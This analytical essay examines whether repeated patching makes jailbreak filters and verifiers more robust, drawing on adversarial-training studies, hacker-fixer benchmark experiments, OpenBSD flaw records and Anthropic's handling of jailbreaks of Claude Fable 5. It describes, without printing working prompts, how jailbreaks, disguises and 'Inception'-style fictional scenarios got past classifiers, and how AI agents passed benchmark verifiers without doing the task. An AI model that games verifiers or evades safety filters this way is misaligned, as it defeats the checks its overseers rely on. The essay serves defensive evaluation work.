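One example can be enough for a filter to block most of a family of jailbreaks. But the researchers had specified the variants in advance, and nobody studied the retrained filter to find out what it still missed. The benchmark therefore doesn't test against an attacker who notices that a method has stopped working and looks for another, as attackers of a deployed product do. It also doesn't test a strategy unrelated to the six it includes, and it assumes that the operator can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards.

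Even a 93.6% cut may not stop someone who can keep trying. If half of all attempts succeeded before the patch, about 3.2% would succeed after it. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would then have a 96% chance of getting through at least once. (Repeated attempts with the same trick are usually not independent, so the real chance would be lower for an attacker who didn't vary them.)

### Human attackers over several rounds

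In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues at Facebook asked online workers to write offensive messages that a classifier would mark as safe. The researchers collected 1,000 such messages, retrained the classifier on them, and sent the workers back to attack the new version. Workers could score up to five points, with two tries for each. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

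The third version of the classifier still did almost as well as the second on messages from the first two rounds. But it had also become more likely to flag ordinary comments. On a test set of Wikipedia comments, it caught about 45 more of every 1,000 offensive comments than the original classifier had, and wrongly flagged about 205 more harmless ones.

In a fourth round, the researchers let workers write their messages as replies in a conversation. "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless on its own but not as an answer to someone who asks whether to hurt themselves. The classifier had been trained only on single messages, and the average score rose back to 2.89. Another figure in the paper suggests an even larger rebound, with 76.8% of messages getting past the classifier, compared with 18.3% in the third round. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since workers with two tries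 per point should have scored about 4.7 at a 76.8% success rate. By either measure, much of the progress disappeared when workers could use the context of a conversation.

The number of rounds was fixed, so the experiment can't show where the score would have settled without the change. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran twenty rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, each taking about a day and producing 550 sentences. The model had to decide whether a sentence followed from a paragraph, which is a different task from moderation. Workers earned a bonus for each sentence that fooled the model but not other people.

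One group of workers attacked a model that the researchers retrained after every round, while another attacked a model that never changed. Over the twenty rounds, the first group's success rate fell and the second group's stayed roughly level. The second group's steady rate makes it unlikely that the first group had simply run out of ideas or lost interest.

Wallace and colleagues stopped after twenty rounds because the model's accuracy was levelling off. By then it answered 84.4% of a separate set of expert-written questions correctly, compared with 93.2% for people, so its error rate was still more than twice theirs. The model, RoBERTa, is small by today's standards, and a current one would probably level off higher. But the range of possible attacks was also unusually narrow, since all the questions concerned the same ten paragraphs and the model had seen about 700 training sentences on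 each. The twenty rounds brought no clear improvement on standard tests about other texts.

### Software repairs under renewed attack

In more recent experiments, AI agents do both the attacking and the repairing. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) report the most lopsided result. They set an attacking agent against a defending agent in five pieces of software with security flaws, and let the attacker read each repair before responding. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code.

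This may mostly reflect bad repairs, even though it looks like an endless supply of new attacks. The attacker also won a round if the repair broke the program or failed to build. In separate tests on the same five pieces of software, seven AI systems averaged a repair score of zero on two and 0.08 out of 1 on a third. Both of the defender's wins came on the one with the highest repair scores. The coverage theorem requires every repair to work, and these agents were poor judges of whether theirs had. In nine of twelve cases where an agent in the separate tests reported a complete repair, the external tests showed that the repair was incomplete.

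The researchers reviewed only five of the rounds in detail. In one, the repair stopped the original attack, but the attacker then read the repair and found a way past it. A broader check found holes that the first test had missed. The original attack no longer worked in 524 of the periods between code changes, but at least one other attack worked in 92 of those (about 18%). This figure includes periods when the defender was still working on the repair. The exact rules for ending an exchange are unavailable, and the total of 115 wins doesn't show whether attacks were becoming harder over time.

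*P2Patch* gives clearer evidence because it separates failed repairs from successful ones that an attacker later got past. For each of 101 known software flaws, one agent wrote a working attack and another repaired the program. Once the repair blocked that attack, the first agent looked for a different way to exploit the same flaw. The final repair had to block every new attack that had worked in any round. A run ended when the attacker found nothing new, or after four rounds.

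| Round | Repairs attacked | New attack found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 41 | 41% |
| 2 | 41 | 15 | 37% |
| 3 | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 50% |

The share in the last column doesn't fall, but repair may still have been working, because a run continued only if the attacker had just succeeded, so the later rounds contain the flaws that were hardest to repair. The number of programs in which the attacker found something new fell from 41 to four. Those four runs ended because they reached the limit, so nobody knows how many more rounds they needed. The software also didn't check whether a new attack was different or just a rewording of an old one, so the true shares may be lower.

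The researchers wrote further attacks by hand and hid them from both agents to measure what the attacker had missed. A repair made in a single pass blocked an average of 78.1% of the attacks that the official fix blocks, and the full procedure raised this to 84.7%. For attacks that the official fix had left open, the share blocked rose from 42.1% to 62.5%. The repeated attacks never made a repair worse on these tests, and most of the gain came in the first two rounds. The full procedure still left many holes open, including in programs where the attacker had given up.

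The researchers repeated the experiment with four AI models. GLM 5.2 found new attacks in the largest share of runs, 47%, and also produced the best repairs, which blocked 92.1% of the hidden attacks that the official fixes block. An operator whose testers keep finding holes may therefore be better off than one whose testers find nothing.

### When the attacker runs out of ideas

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) show how misleading it can be when an attacker stops finding exploits. They studied tests that score AI agents. Each test has a *verifier*, a program that checks whether the agent did its task, and agents often find ways to pass without doing it. A verifier is like a moderation filter because it should let honest solutions through and block the rest.

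In their procedure, a "hacker" agent tries to pass without doing the task, a "fixer" changes the verifier to block the trick, and a "solver" checks that honest solutions still pass. They first applied it to 100 tasks from KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write fast code for graphics chips. All 100 tasks use the same verifier, so a fix for one could help the others. The researchers ran the procedure for about 24 hours, completing fourteen iterations, and then tested the results with 133 attacks based on tricks published by others.

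To save time, they replaced the solver on KernelBench with a single reference solution, which turned out to be a mistake. The reference solution didn't use the standard way of submitting such code. When the fixer blocked that method along with the tricks, the reference solution still passed and nobody noticed. The researchers later had a model loosen the rules responsible and tested both versions:

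| Verifier | Published tricks that passed | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 98% |
| Iteration 5, as the fixer left it | 5% | 0% |
| Iteration 5, loosened | 41% | 98% |
| Iteration 8, as the fixer left it | 0% | 0% |
| Iteration 8, loosened | 0% | 98% |
| Iteration 11, as the fixer left it | 0% | 94% |
| Final, as the fixer left it | 0% | 0% |
| Final, loosened | 0% | 98% |

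At iteration 5, more than half of the apparent security came from blocking honest solutions, and it disappeared when the researchers let them through again. By iteration 8, the verifier could block every published trick and still accept honest work, but only after someone had removed the excessive rules. At iteration 11, the fixer found and corrected the overblocking on its own, then copied the old rules back in from other tasks, which brought back a false positive rather than a vulnerability.

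The hacker was still finding new tricks when the fourteen iterations ended, even though none of the 133 published attacks had worked since iteration 8. A score of zero on a fixed list of attacks shows only that the verifier blocks the attacks on that list. Someone who saw only that score would have thought the work was finished at iteration 8.

The opposite error, counting a vulnerable verifier as robust, is worse. In another version of the experiment, the hacker couldn't read the verifier's code and tasks didn't share fixes. This hacker gave up after two iterations, so the verifier counted as robust, but 52% of the published tricks still worked.

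KernelBench is a favourable case because repairs from dozens of tasks went into one verifier. The results were weaker on Terminal Bench, where Zhong and colleagues used 77 tasks that were more varied. The procedure ran for up to ten iterations per task and ended early if the hacker failed three times in a row. Afterwards, published tricks worked 39% of the time, down from 50%, and the success rate of a stronger model that attacked without hints fell from 39% to 17%. The verifiers also accepted fewer honest solutions, 65% compared with 76% before.

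Some of the remaining loopholes can't be closed by changing the verifier. One task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but just deleting the file leaves the verifier with the same evidence. A verifier that rejected this shortcut would also reject the correct solution. The designers would have to change the test environment so that the verifier had more evidence to check.

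### Training attackers and defenders together

In these experiments the attacking agent stayed the same, although it could learn from what had failed earlier in the run. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) retrained both sides. Four attacking models wrote program changes that hid a known type of security weakness, and four defending models reviewed them. An attacker earned a reward only if the program still worked, a real exploit succeeded and the defenders missed the weakness or weren't sure of it. Some changes contained no weakness, so defenders couldn't do well by rejecting everything. Training lasted a fixed 1,000 rounds.

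Both sides improved. The attackers' evasion score against the original defenders rose from 0.19 to 0.37, on a scale where 1 would mean that every attack worked and went unnoticed. The defenders' accuracy against the original attackers rose from 62% to 89%. But the attackers' evasion score against the current defenders stayed around 0.14, with no significant trend.

This is probably the clearest experimental example of a steady state. An operator in this position would see the same share of attacks get through month after month. If the operator stopped patching, the attackers would have a fixed target and the share would probably rise, as it did against the original defenders. The operator might miss this and conclude from the steady share that patching was useless. The level may also depend on the experiment's limits. The attackers could choose how to hide a weakness, but the researchers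 chose its type and location, so no attacker could invent a new kind of weakness.

The defenders' skill was also rather specific to the program they had trained on. They scored 87.0% on new examples from that program and 64.8% on examples from four unfamiliar programs, where guessing would score 50%.

The researchers used the same method to train a filter against jailbreaks. On a fixed set of 1,725 test prompts, attack success was 36.0% without a filter, 8.9% with an existing filter called WildGuard and 4.6% with the new one. Refusals of safe prompts rose only from 2.1% to 3.8%. When the trained attackers rewrote prompts, 27.8% got past WildGuard and 9.3% got past the new filter. The two tests used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but the trained attackers' prompts succeeded at least twice as often against each filter as the fixed prompts did.

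### Did OpenBSD's old code run out of flaws?

These experiments lasted days or weeks. For a record of many years, we have to turn to ordinary software. The best-known case is OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. *Milk or Wine* (2006) traced every security flaw reported in OpenBSD from May 1998 to November 2005 back to the version that introduced it. Ozment and Schechter wanted to know whether people were finding fewer flaws over time in the code that already existed in 1998.

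Old code that nobody changes comes fairly close to the conditions of the coverage theorem, because it contains a finite number of flaws and a repair normally stays in place. Of the 140 flaws in the study, 87 were in the original code. Developers fixed 39 of these during the first five versions, 33 during the next five and 15 during the last five, with a new version about every six months. Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence that the rate of flaw reports was falling.

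It fell slowly, though. The median flaw in the original code survived for at least 2.6 years after the study began. Replacing old code didn't remove the problem either, because at least 61% of the lines in the 2005 version had not changed since 1998. The developers had also added or altered millions of lines, in which people had already found 53 flaws.

A fall in reports could also mean that fewer people were looking. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they had no measure of how many people examined the code, how skilled those people were or how long they spent. Ozment and Schechter also treated a flaw as fixed from the first attempt to repair it, even if that attempt was faulty, so the study doesn't measure how often repairs failed.

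Ozment and Schechter were responding to Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, which found no clear sign that finding and fixing flaws made software much better. Rescorla's data, which covered systems including Windows NT 4.0 and two versions of Unix, could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a piece of software at a constant rate for many years. The difference in software may partly explain the different results, since Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD because its developers worked so hard on security. If the rate had not declined even in OpenBSD, a decline in other systems would have been unlikely.

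Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the record to 2020 in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They collected 263 flaws in OpenBSD over 22 years and 1,630 in the Firefox browser over nine. The number of remaining flaws was falling in both, but newer code was not necessarily safer than older code. Patching seems to have reduced the existing flaws while developers kept adding new ones.

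A count like this includes only flaws that somebody found. Six years after the Firefox data ended, Mozilla's developers used AI models to find nearly 300 more. Some of those flaws may have been new, but better tools for finding flaws can still end a decline in discoveries.

### Estimating what nobody has found

If two teams search the same system separately, the overlap between their results gives an estimate of how many holes both missed. Suppose one team finds 40 holes, the other finds 30, and 12 holes are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If its 30 holes are also 30% of all the holes, the total is about 100. The two teams have found 58 different holes between them (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 remain unseen.

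The estimated total is the product of the two teams' counts divided by the overlap, here 40 × 30 / 12. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and counting the marked ones in a second catch.

The method assumes that the second team is equally likely to find a hole whether or not the first team found it. But some holes are much easier to find than others, and both teams tend to find the easy ones. If a system has 50 easy holes and 450 hard ones, and each team finds 60% of the easy holes and 2% of the hard ones, each team lists 39 holes, and about 18 are on both lists. The method then gives an estimate of about 84 holes in total, when there are 500.

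Teams that use similar tools make the same error. Zhong and colleagues note that AI models of the same generation tend to produce similar attacks. They find this reassuring, since a defender's model is then likely to find the attacks an attacker's model will try. But it makes the overlap estimate too low, because two models that find the same holes and miss the same others make the system look almost fully patched. If the teams instead divide the work between them, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. With only three holes in common, the teams in the first example would estimate a total of 400.

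The holes must also stay open until both teams have finished. Mozilla fixed the holes its first AI model had found before trying the stronger one, so the second model could not find them again. An operator using this method has to postpone some repairs or give the second team a copy of the old system. Making a copy takes little effort and is the better choice when delaying repairs on a live service would be too dangerous.

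Somebody also has to decide when two reports describe the same hole. For OpenBSD, Ozment and Schechter counted closely related flaws as one if people identified them within a few days of each other. In a chat filter, two spellings of a banned word could be two holes or two examples of one. Counting them separately makes the overlap smaller and the estimated total larger, while counting each family of related spellings as one hole gives an estimate of the number of families.

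Even if all this goes well, the estimate is imprecise when the overlap is small, because the overlap varies by chance. If there are 100 holes and two teams find 40 and 30 of them at random, the overlap could easily be anywhere from 8 to 16. An overlap of 8 gives an estimate of 150 holes in total, and an overlap of 16 gives 75, so the estimated number of unseen holes could be anything from about 20 to nearly 90.

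The estimate also covers only the kinds of holes that the teams could have found. Two teams testing the offensive-language classifier with single messages might have found nearly the same holes and concluded that few remained, but both would have missed the replies that were offensive only in the context of a conversation.

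## How do AI companies patch jailbreaks, and do the patches hold?

AI companies can't count on their own testers to find every hole, so they also search old conversations for jailbreaks that worked and pay outsiders to report them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, does this for models that might significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

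### From a report to a repaired filter

A request for help with such a weapon has to get past several safeguards. Anthropic trains the model to refuse. Classifiers, which are also language models, read the request and the answer during the conversation and can block the answer. After the conversation, more powerful classifiers check for jailbreaks that the first ones missed. These can be slower because nobody is waiting for a reply. The New York Times' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) cites experts who consider tracking misuse a weak defence, because companies have so much activity to watch and don't want to bar legitimate users.

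Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* explains how the company trains the live classifiers. Anthropic starts with written rules about what to allow and what to forbid, such as allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. With Claude's help, it generates many requests and answers, both allowed and forbidden, then translates some into other languages and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. When someone reports a new jailbreak, the company can rewrite examples in that style too.

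Anthropic pays $1,500 to $26,000 for a report of a universal jailbreak, and pays more for jailbreaks that work on more questions and get better answers. Contractors also watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen passwords. By the company's calculation, a skilled person who needs 50 hours to find a top-priced jailbreak earns $520 an hour. Most people who try would earn nothing. In an earlier public challenge, 339 participants got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got through all eight. Those four each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average.

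The jailbreaks also seemed to make the answers worse. On seven of the eight questions, the average answer that passed contained fewer of the expected details than the average answer from an unguarded model. This probably exaggerates the damage, because participants moved on as soon as an answer was good enough.

How Anthropic responds to a jailbreak depends on how many people know about it, how much it unlocks, how much work a fix would take and how badly the fix would affect legitimate users. Adjusting the classifiers often takes one to ten days. The company can retrain a classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in an hour or two, but deploying it can take days. If a jailbreak exposes a fundamental weakness, Anthropic may need a new kind of defence, which takes weeks or months.

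### What retraining on variants achieves

Anthropic uses the method Peng and colleagues tested, retraining the classifier on machine-written variations of a reported jailbreak. To test this against later attacks, the company took about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an early version of its classifiers and split them in half by date. Training on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%.

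This is a better test than most, because people may have invented new methods by the time they wrote the later prompts. But they wrote those prompts to beat the old classifier, not the retrained one, so this test, like RapidResponseBench, doesn't measure how well a patch holds up against people who adapt to it. Anthropic expects some attacks to get round this kind of defence entirely.

The retrained classifier also blocked more harmless questions. On GPQA-bio, a set of difficult biology questions, the false-positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Most people never ask a chatbot such specialised questions, but a biologist might. If every patch added another 3.6 percentage points, five more patches would bring the rate to nearly 40%. Anthropic thought it could probably limit the increase by adding harmless advanced biology to the training data.

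### A working jailbreak on one day in five or ten

Anthropic predicted that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. This describes a steady state in which people still sometimes break the filter. The prediction would hold if people broke it every week and Anthropic repaired it within a day, or if they broke it every three months and each repair took ten days.

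Either might be enough against the threat Anthropic considers most likely. The company assumes that an amateur would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that stopped working after a few days would leave the project unfinished. But someone who got a usable plan in one long session would need the jailbreak to work for only a day, and Anthropic admits it can't say with confidence how likely this is.

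The prediction also leaves out jailbreaks that people keep to themselves. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that someone would find one long before the bounty hunters and other testers did. That depends on the bounty being attractive enough, so the company planned to check whether jailbreaks were worth more on the black market. Anthropic also lets customers with a legitimate need apply for access without the classifiers, so fewer people have a reason to look for a jailbreak.

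Anthropic expected its system to become more robust with repeated patches, because training against one kind of jailbreak had sometimes helped against entirely different ones. Testing this would require a record of when each universal jailbreak became public and when it stopped working.

Patches to a classifier have no effect while it is switched off. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company's bioweapon classifiers were off for those chats over a period of eleven months. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it would treat a failure of its output classifiers as somewhat worse than a period with a universal jailbreak, and that it expected such failures to be rare. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the risk was probably lower than if the classifiers had been off for everyone.

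### How a reported bypass took Fable 5 offline

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers meant to block the model's most dangerous hacking abilities.

Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls on both models, requiring Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those in the United States. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

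The government's worry was understandable. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was the same model with more safeguards, so anyone who got past them might be able to use the same capabilities.

Anthropic argued that the Amazon researchers' technique gave access only to routine defensive work, which Fable 5's safeguards had been blocking out of caution. In its tests, less capable models such as its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an exploit.

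Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a pioneer of bug bounties, said that she was the only outside expert to have read the research paper and that the supposed jailbreak was an ordinary request to fix some code (Lyons, 2026, *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*). In a passage that the software developer Willison (2026) quotes, she argues that defenders find, fix and test bugs this way every day. In her view, Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

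Anthropic blocked the technique anyway. It worked with the government to train a new classifier, which stopped the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. The company admitted that the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, much as Moussouris had predicted.

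The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is less clear how much security the new classifier added.

When the classifier blocked a request to Fable 5, the system passed it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had been able to identify the same flaws. The user might therefore still have got much the same help. This fits Anthropic's aim of withholding abilities that only its strongest model had, rather than stopping people from finding bugs. But it means the 99% describes how often the new classifier kept Fable 5 from answering, not how often users failed to get an answer.

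### The safety margin

Fable 5 was blocking routine defensive work because Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to stop some requests that were probably harmless. The company calls this a *safety margin*. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 by how dangerous they look, and harmful ones normally score above 70. If the operator blocks only scores above 70, a slight disguise that lowers a harmful request's score from 75 to 65 gets it through.

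If the operator blocks everything above 50 instead, the same disguise no longer works for the harmful request. It still works for a request that would have scored 55, but that request was probably harmless. Blocking everything above 30 would protect against disguises that take up to 40 points off the score, but it would also block all the harmless requests that score between 30 and 70.

Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any of its earlier models. It calls a jailbreak *minor* if it unlocks only behaviour inside the margin, or sometimes answers to requests that could be either defensive or harmful. A *narrow harmful* jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks. By the end of June, the company considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 minor and had begun to work with other companies on a common severity scale.

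A margin helps most against disguises that make a request look somewhat less dangerous. A very good disguise might lower the request's score from 90 to 5, and no tolerable margin would be wide enough to catch it. The operator then has to rely on the model's refusal, the classifier that checks the answer, or later monitoring.

People can also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. In June a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots as evidence of getting useful information on sensitive subjects, including chemistry and explosives, from Fable 5. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass its core safeguards and provide meaningful assistance. That definition is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but it also lets a company leave a bypass off its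 list of jailbreaks without fixing it, so a shorter list doesn't necessarily mean the filter is stronger.

### Why 99% on one technique doesn't measure the next

Anthropic trained the new classifier to block the technique in the Amazon report, and the 99% measures how well it does that. The next person to attack Fable 5 will probably know that this technique no longer works and use a different one.

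Suppose ten techniques each get past a filter half the time, and the operator learns of one and blocks it 99% of the time. Someone who picks a technique at random now succeeds about 45% of the time, down from 50%. Someone who knows which technique was patched can use another and still succeed half the time. A patch that also weakened the other nine would help far more, but a test of only the patched technique would show the same 99% block rate.

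A filter can block nearly all known jailbreaks and still be vulnerable to new ones, as Anthropic's own tests from 2025 show. The company applied a variety of known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions to make about 10,000 test prompts, and its new classifiers blocked 99.7% of the prompts or the answers to them. Yet bounty hunters and other testers still found several methods that extracted dangerous information. In most cases the answers were much poorer than an unguarded model's, and Anthropic found a remedy for each method. But nobody could have predicted from the 99.7% block rate how many new methods people would find or how good the answers would be.

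A more useful measure would be how long skilled people take to find a new jailbreak after each patch. In the public challenge, the fastest of the four successful participants took about 33 hours. If that time rose to 60 hours after one round of patches and 120 after the next, the patches would be making new jailbreaks harder to find, but if it stayed at 33, they would only be fixing the jailbreaks already found. The company would need testers of similar skill each time, preferably including some who had not seen the earlier versions. Along with Fable 5's return, Anthropic announced a programme on HackerOne, a bug-bounty platform, for reports of possible cybersecurity jailbreaks. The dates of these reports could help measure this, though they wouldn't show how many hours people had spent searching.

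The Amazon case was also hard to generalise from. If Moussouris is right, the technique resembled what programmers routinely ask for, so a classifier that blocked a much wider range of similar requests would also block a lot of ordinary programming. An operator can often block a whole family of spelling tricks or encoded messages without blocking many harmless messages, because harmless messages rarely look like that.

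### Unblocking harmless requests

Anthropic had been even stricter about biology. It released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and a less capable model answered them instead, which the company calls a *fallback*. Anthropic knew this would frustrate people with ordinary questions about symptoms or lab results, but waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

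This reverses the usual cycle, because the operator has to find false positives instead of missed evasions, and people who are wrongly blocked have good reason to report it.

In August, Anthropic loosened the filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company rewrote the classifier's rules with detailed exemptions for benign uses, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. If the new classifier still blocks everything it should, at least about 85% of the earlier fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic now considers safe to answer.

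The new classifier still blocks questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remains of little use for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic wants to give approved researchers in those fields separate access. For cybersecurity, it reported 60% fewer false positives with the next version, Fable 5.1. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 85% for biology, which counts all fallbacks, including justified ones.

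Both changes show that false positives don't have to increase with every patch. But the filters may not have become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, because an operator can also reduce false positives by accepting more misses. Anthropic checked that the biology classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but misses could still have increased slightly. To rule this out, the company would have to compare how the old and new classifiers handle the same attacks.

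A smaller safety margin may also let through some jailbreaks that were previously blocked. In the scoring example, a jailbreak that lowers a harmful request's score from 90 to 40 fails when the operator blocks everything above 30. If the operator later raises the threshold to 50 to spare harmless requests, the same jailbreak works. Besides moving the threshold, Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, but it would still have needed to retest old jailbreaks, including those that had failed because the earlier filter was so strict.

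### A "resolved" jailbreak that worked again

In March 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, which passes reports of security flaws to the companies responsible, notified OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others of a jailbreak called Inception. The security researcher Dave Kuszmar had discovered the jailbreak, which relies on fictional scenarios. The center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), published that April, lists eight affected services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Almost the same wording worked on several models. One report can therefore alert the whole industry, but each company still has to fix its own models.

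According to the notice, various companies had issued statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. It includes no statement from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, only one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in the system's architecture. Notices about ordinary software usually name the version that contains the fix, so anyone can check. This one gives no such details for any of the AI services, and outsiders could find out whether a fix had lasted only by trying the jailbreak again.

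AInauten News' *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026) summarises a July 2026 article of the same name in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, about several methods Kuszmar had found to work on nearly all major language models. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report from December, says that two of his seven jailbreaks had worked on Claude and that Anthropic marked them "resolved" after he reported them. A few days before the company went public, he tried the Inception jailbreak again and found Claude vulnerable to the same prompts. He also says that Anthropic did not answer his emails about it.

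If this is right, either the patch failed to hold or the hole was never properly closed. "Resolved" might have meant only that somebody had closed the report. Anthropic might also have fixed the model it offered at the time but not a later one, or fixed Claude in one product but not in another. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing which version Kuszmar tested each time and through which product.

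Chance may also play a part, since a model's answers vary. If a patch had reduced a jailbreak's success rate from 80% to 1%, someone who tried it 100 times would still have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, even though the patch had not weakened. But if Kuszmar succeeded on his first few attempts, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

Kuszmar argues that even the simplest blocklist would have been enough. He is probably right about his own prompts, but a list of their exact wording would not have stopped anyone who changed a few words. Such a list would be most useful for keeping track of which jailbreaks to retest.

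### How new models and retraining reopen holes

Where a company patches a jailbreak affects how long the patch lasts. If the company trains a model to refuse, the next model will have the patch only if the company repeats the training and it works again. A patch to a separate classifier is more likely to survive, because the classifier can stay in place when the company replaces the model behind it.

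Anthropic's classifiers cover only a few subjects, however. According to iGuRu.gr, Kuszmar's jailbreaks had gotten various models to give instructions for making petrol bombs and methamphetamine, and advice on enriching uranium for weapons. Only uranium enrichment clearly falls within the subjects in Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report. For the other two, the main safeguard may have been Claude's training to refuse, which Anthropic has to repeat for each new model.

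A jailbreak that failed because the model couldn't understand it can also start to work on a more capable model, even if the company hasn't weakened any safeguard. When Anthropic tested its classifiers in 2025, it left out disguises that were too complex for even an unguarded model to understand, but a later model may understand them.

Classifiers change too. Anthropic warned that the results of its public challenge might not apply to the classifiers it deployed, which were smaller and had a lower target for false positives. New versions can also regress. Ghiani and colleagues found this with malware classifiers, and the red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 found it with language models.

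Companies can look for such reversals by running old jailbreaks against every new version. Anthropic did something similar in 2025 with attacks that had drawn detailed answers out of an early classifier system. Its previous system blocked 93.1% of them and its new one blocked 98.3%. The new system did better overall, but some of the 1.7% that got through might have been attacks that the previous system had blocked. Only comparing the two systems' results on each attack would show whether any were.

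One attempt per jailbreak isn't enough, because chance affects the results. To be 95% confident that a jailbreak now works less than 1% of the time, a company has to try it 299 times without success. For 500 old jailbreaks, that is about 150,000 attempts for every new version. This would be far too much work for people but is manageable for software. Anthropic's contractors alone had about 400,000 exchanges a day during the months without bioweapon classifiers. The company would also need new variations of each jailbreak, since a classifier may have learned to recognise the exact wording in the collection.

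A developer can release a safer version of a model, but it cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded. Some developers publish their models for anyone to copy and modify, and users can remove the refusal training from these models with very little effort, according to The New York Times. "Now you can just do it from your phone," the head of the AI security company Alice told the newspaper.

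## Which side adapts faster?

A company that runs its model on its own servers can patch it, but people can keep using an evasion until the patch arrives. Each round has four intervals: the time it takes for someone to find an evasion, for other people to learn of it, for the company to notice it, and for the company to deploy a fix. The second and third intervals overlap, since both can begin as soon as someone finds the evasion.

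Fixing evasions faster shortens only the time between noticing an evasion and patching it. Suppose evaders take 30 days to find an evasion, the operator takes 20 days to notice it and 5 more to fix it, and the evaders then start looking for a new one. The filter has a working hole for 25 of every 55 days, or 45% of the time. Cutting the repair time from 5 days to 1 lowers this only to 41%, while cutting the time to notice from 20 days to 5 lowers it to 25%. A more general patch can also help by making the next evasion harder to find. If the search takes 60 days instead of 30, and the operator still takes 25 days to notice and fix the evasion, the share falls to 29%.

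Anthropic's prediction that a universal jailbreak will be public on at most 10 to 20% of days therefore depends heavily on evaders taking a long time to find new ones. If noticing and fixing a jailbreak takes five days, staying at 10% requires 45 days after each fix in which nobody has a working jailbreak. The boy who beat the safe-word menus in KA-Worlds needed only minutes, and no repair schedule could have kept up with him. Evaders can also start looking before the old evasion fails, or keep a few in reserve, in which case there may always be one that works.

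As an evasion spreads, it does more harm but becomes easier to notice. An operator would like to learn of a jailbreak while only one person knows it. In a draft scale for rating jailbreaks used in hacking, Anthropic scores how easily an attacker could obtain the technique separately from how many tasks it works on. A public technique scores highest for ease of access, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero. Anthropic may raise the overall rating if a jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability of the model and would take a long time to patch. Secrecy is especially valuable in that case because the operator can't do much to shorten the patching time.

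### A model of attackers gathering around a hole

*Queueing theory*, the mathematics of waiting lines, can be used to study these intervals together. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats the open flaws in a computer system as jobs waiting for service, so the backlog grows when flaws arrive faster than the operator can patch them. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, October 2026) adds a growing crowd of attackers around each flaw, modeled as a *branching process*, a population whose members can each bring in more members, as in an epidemic.

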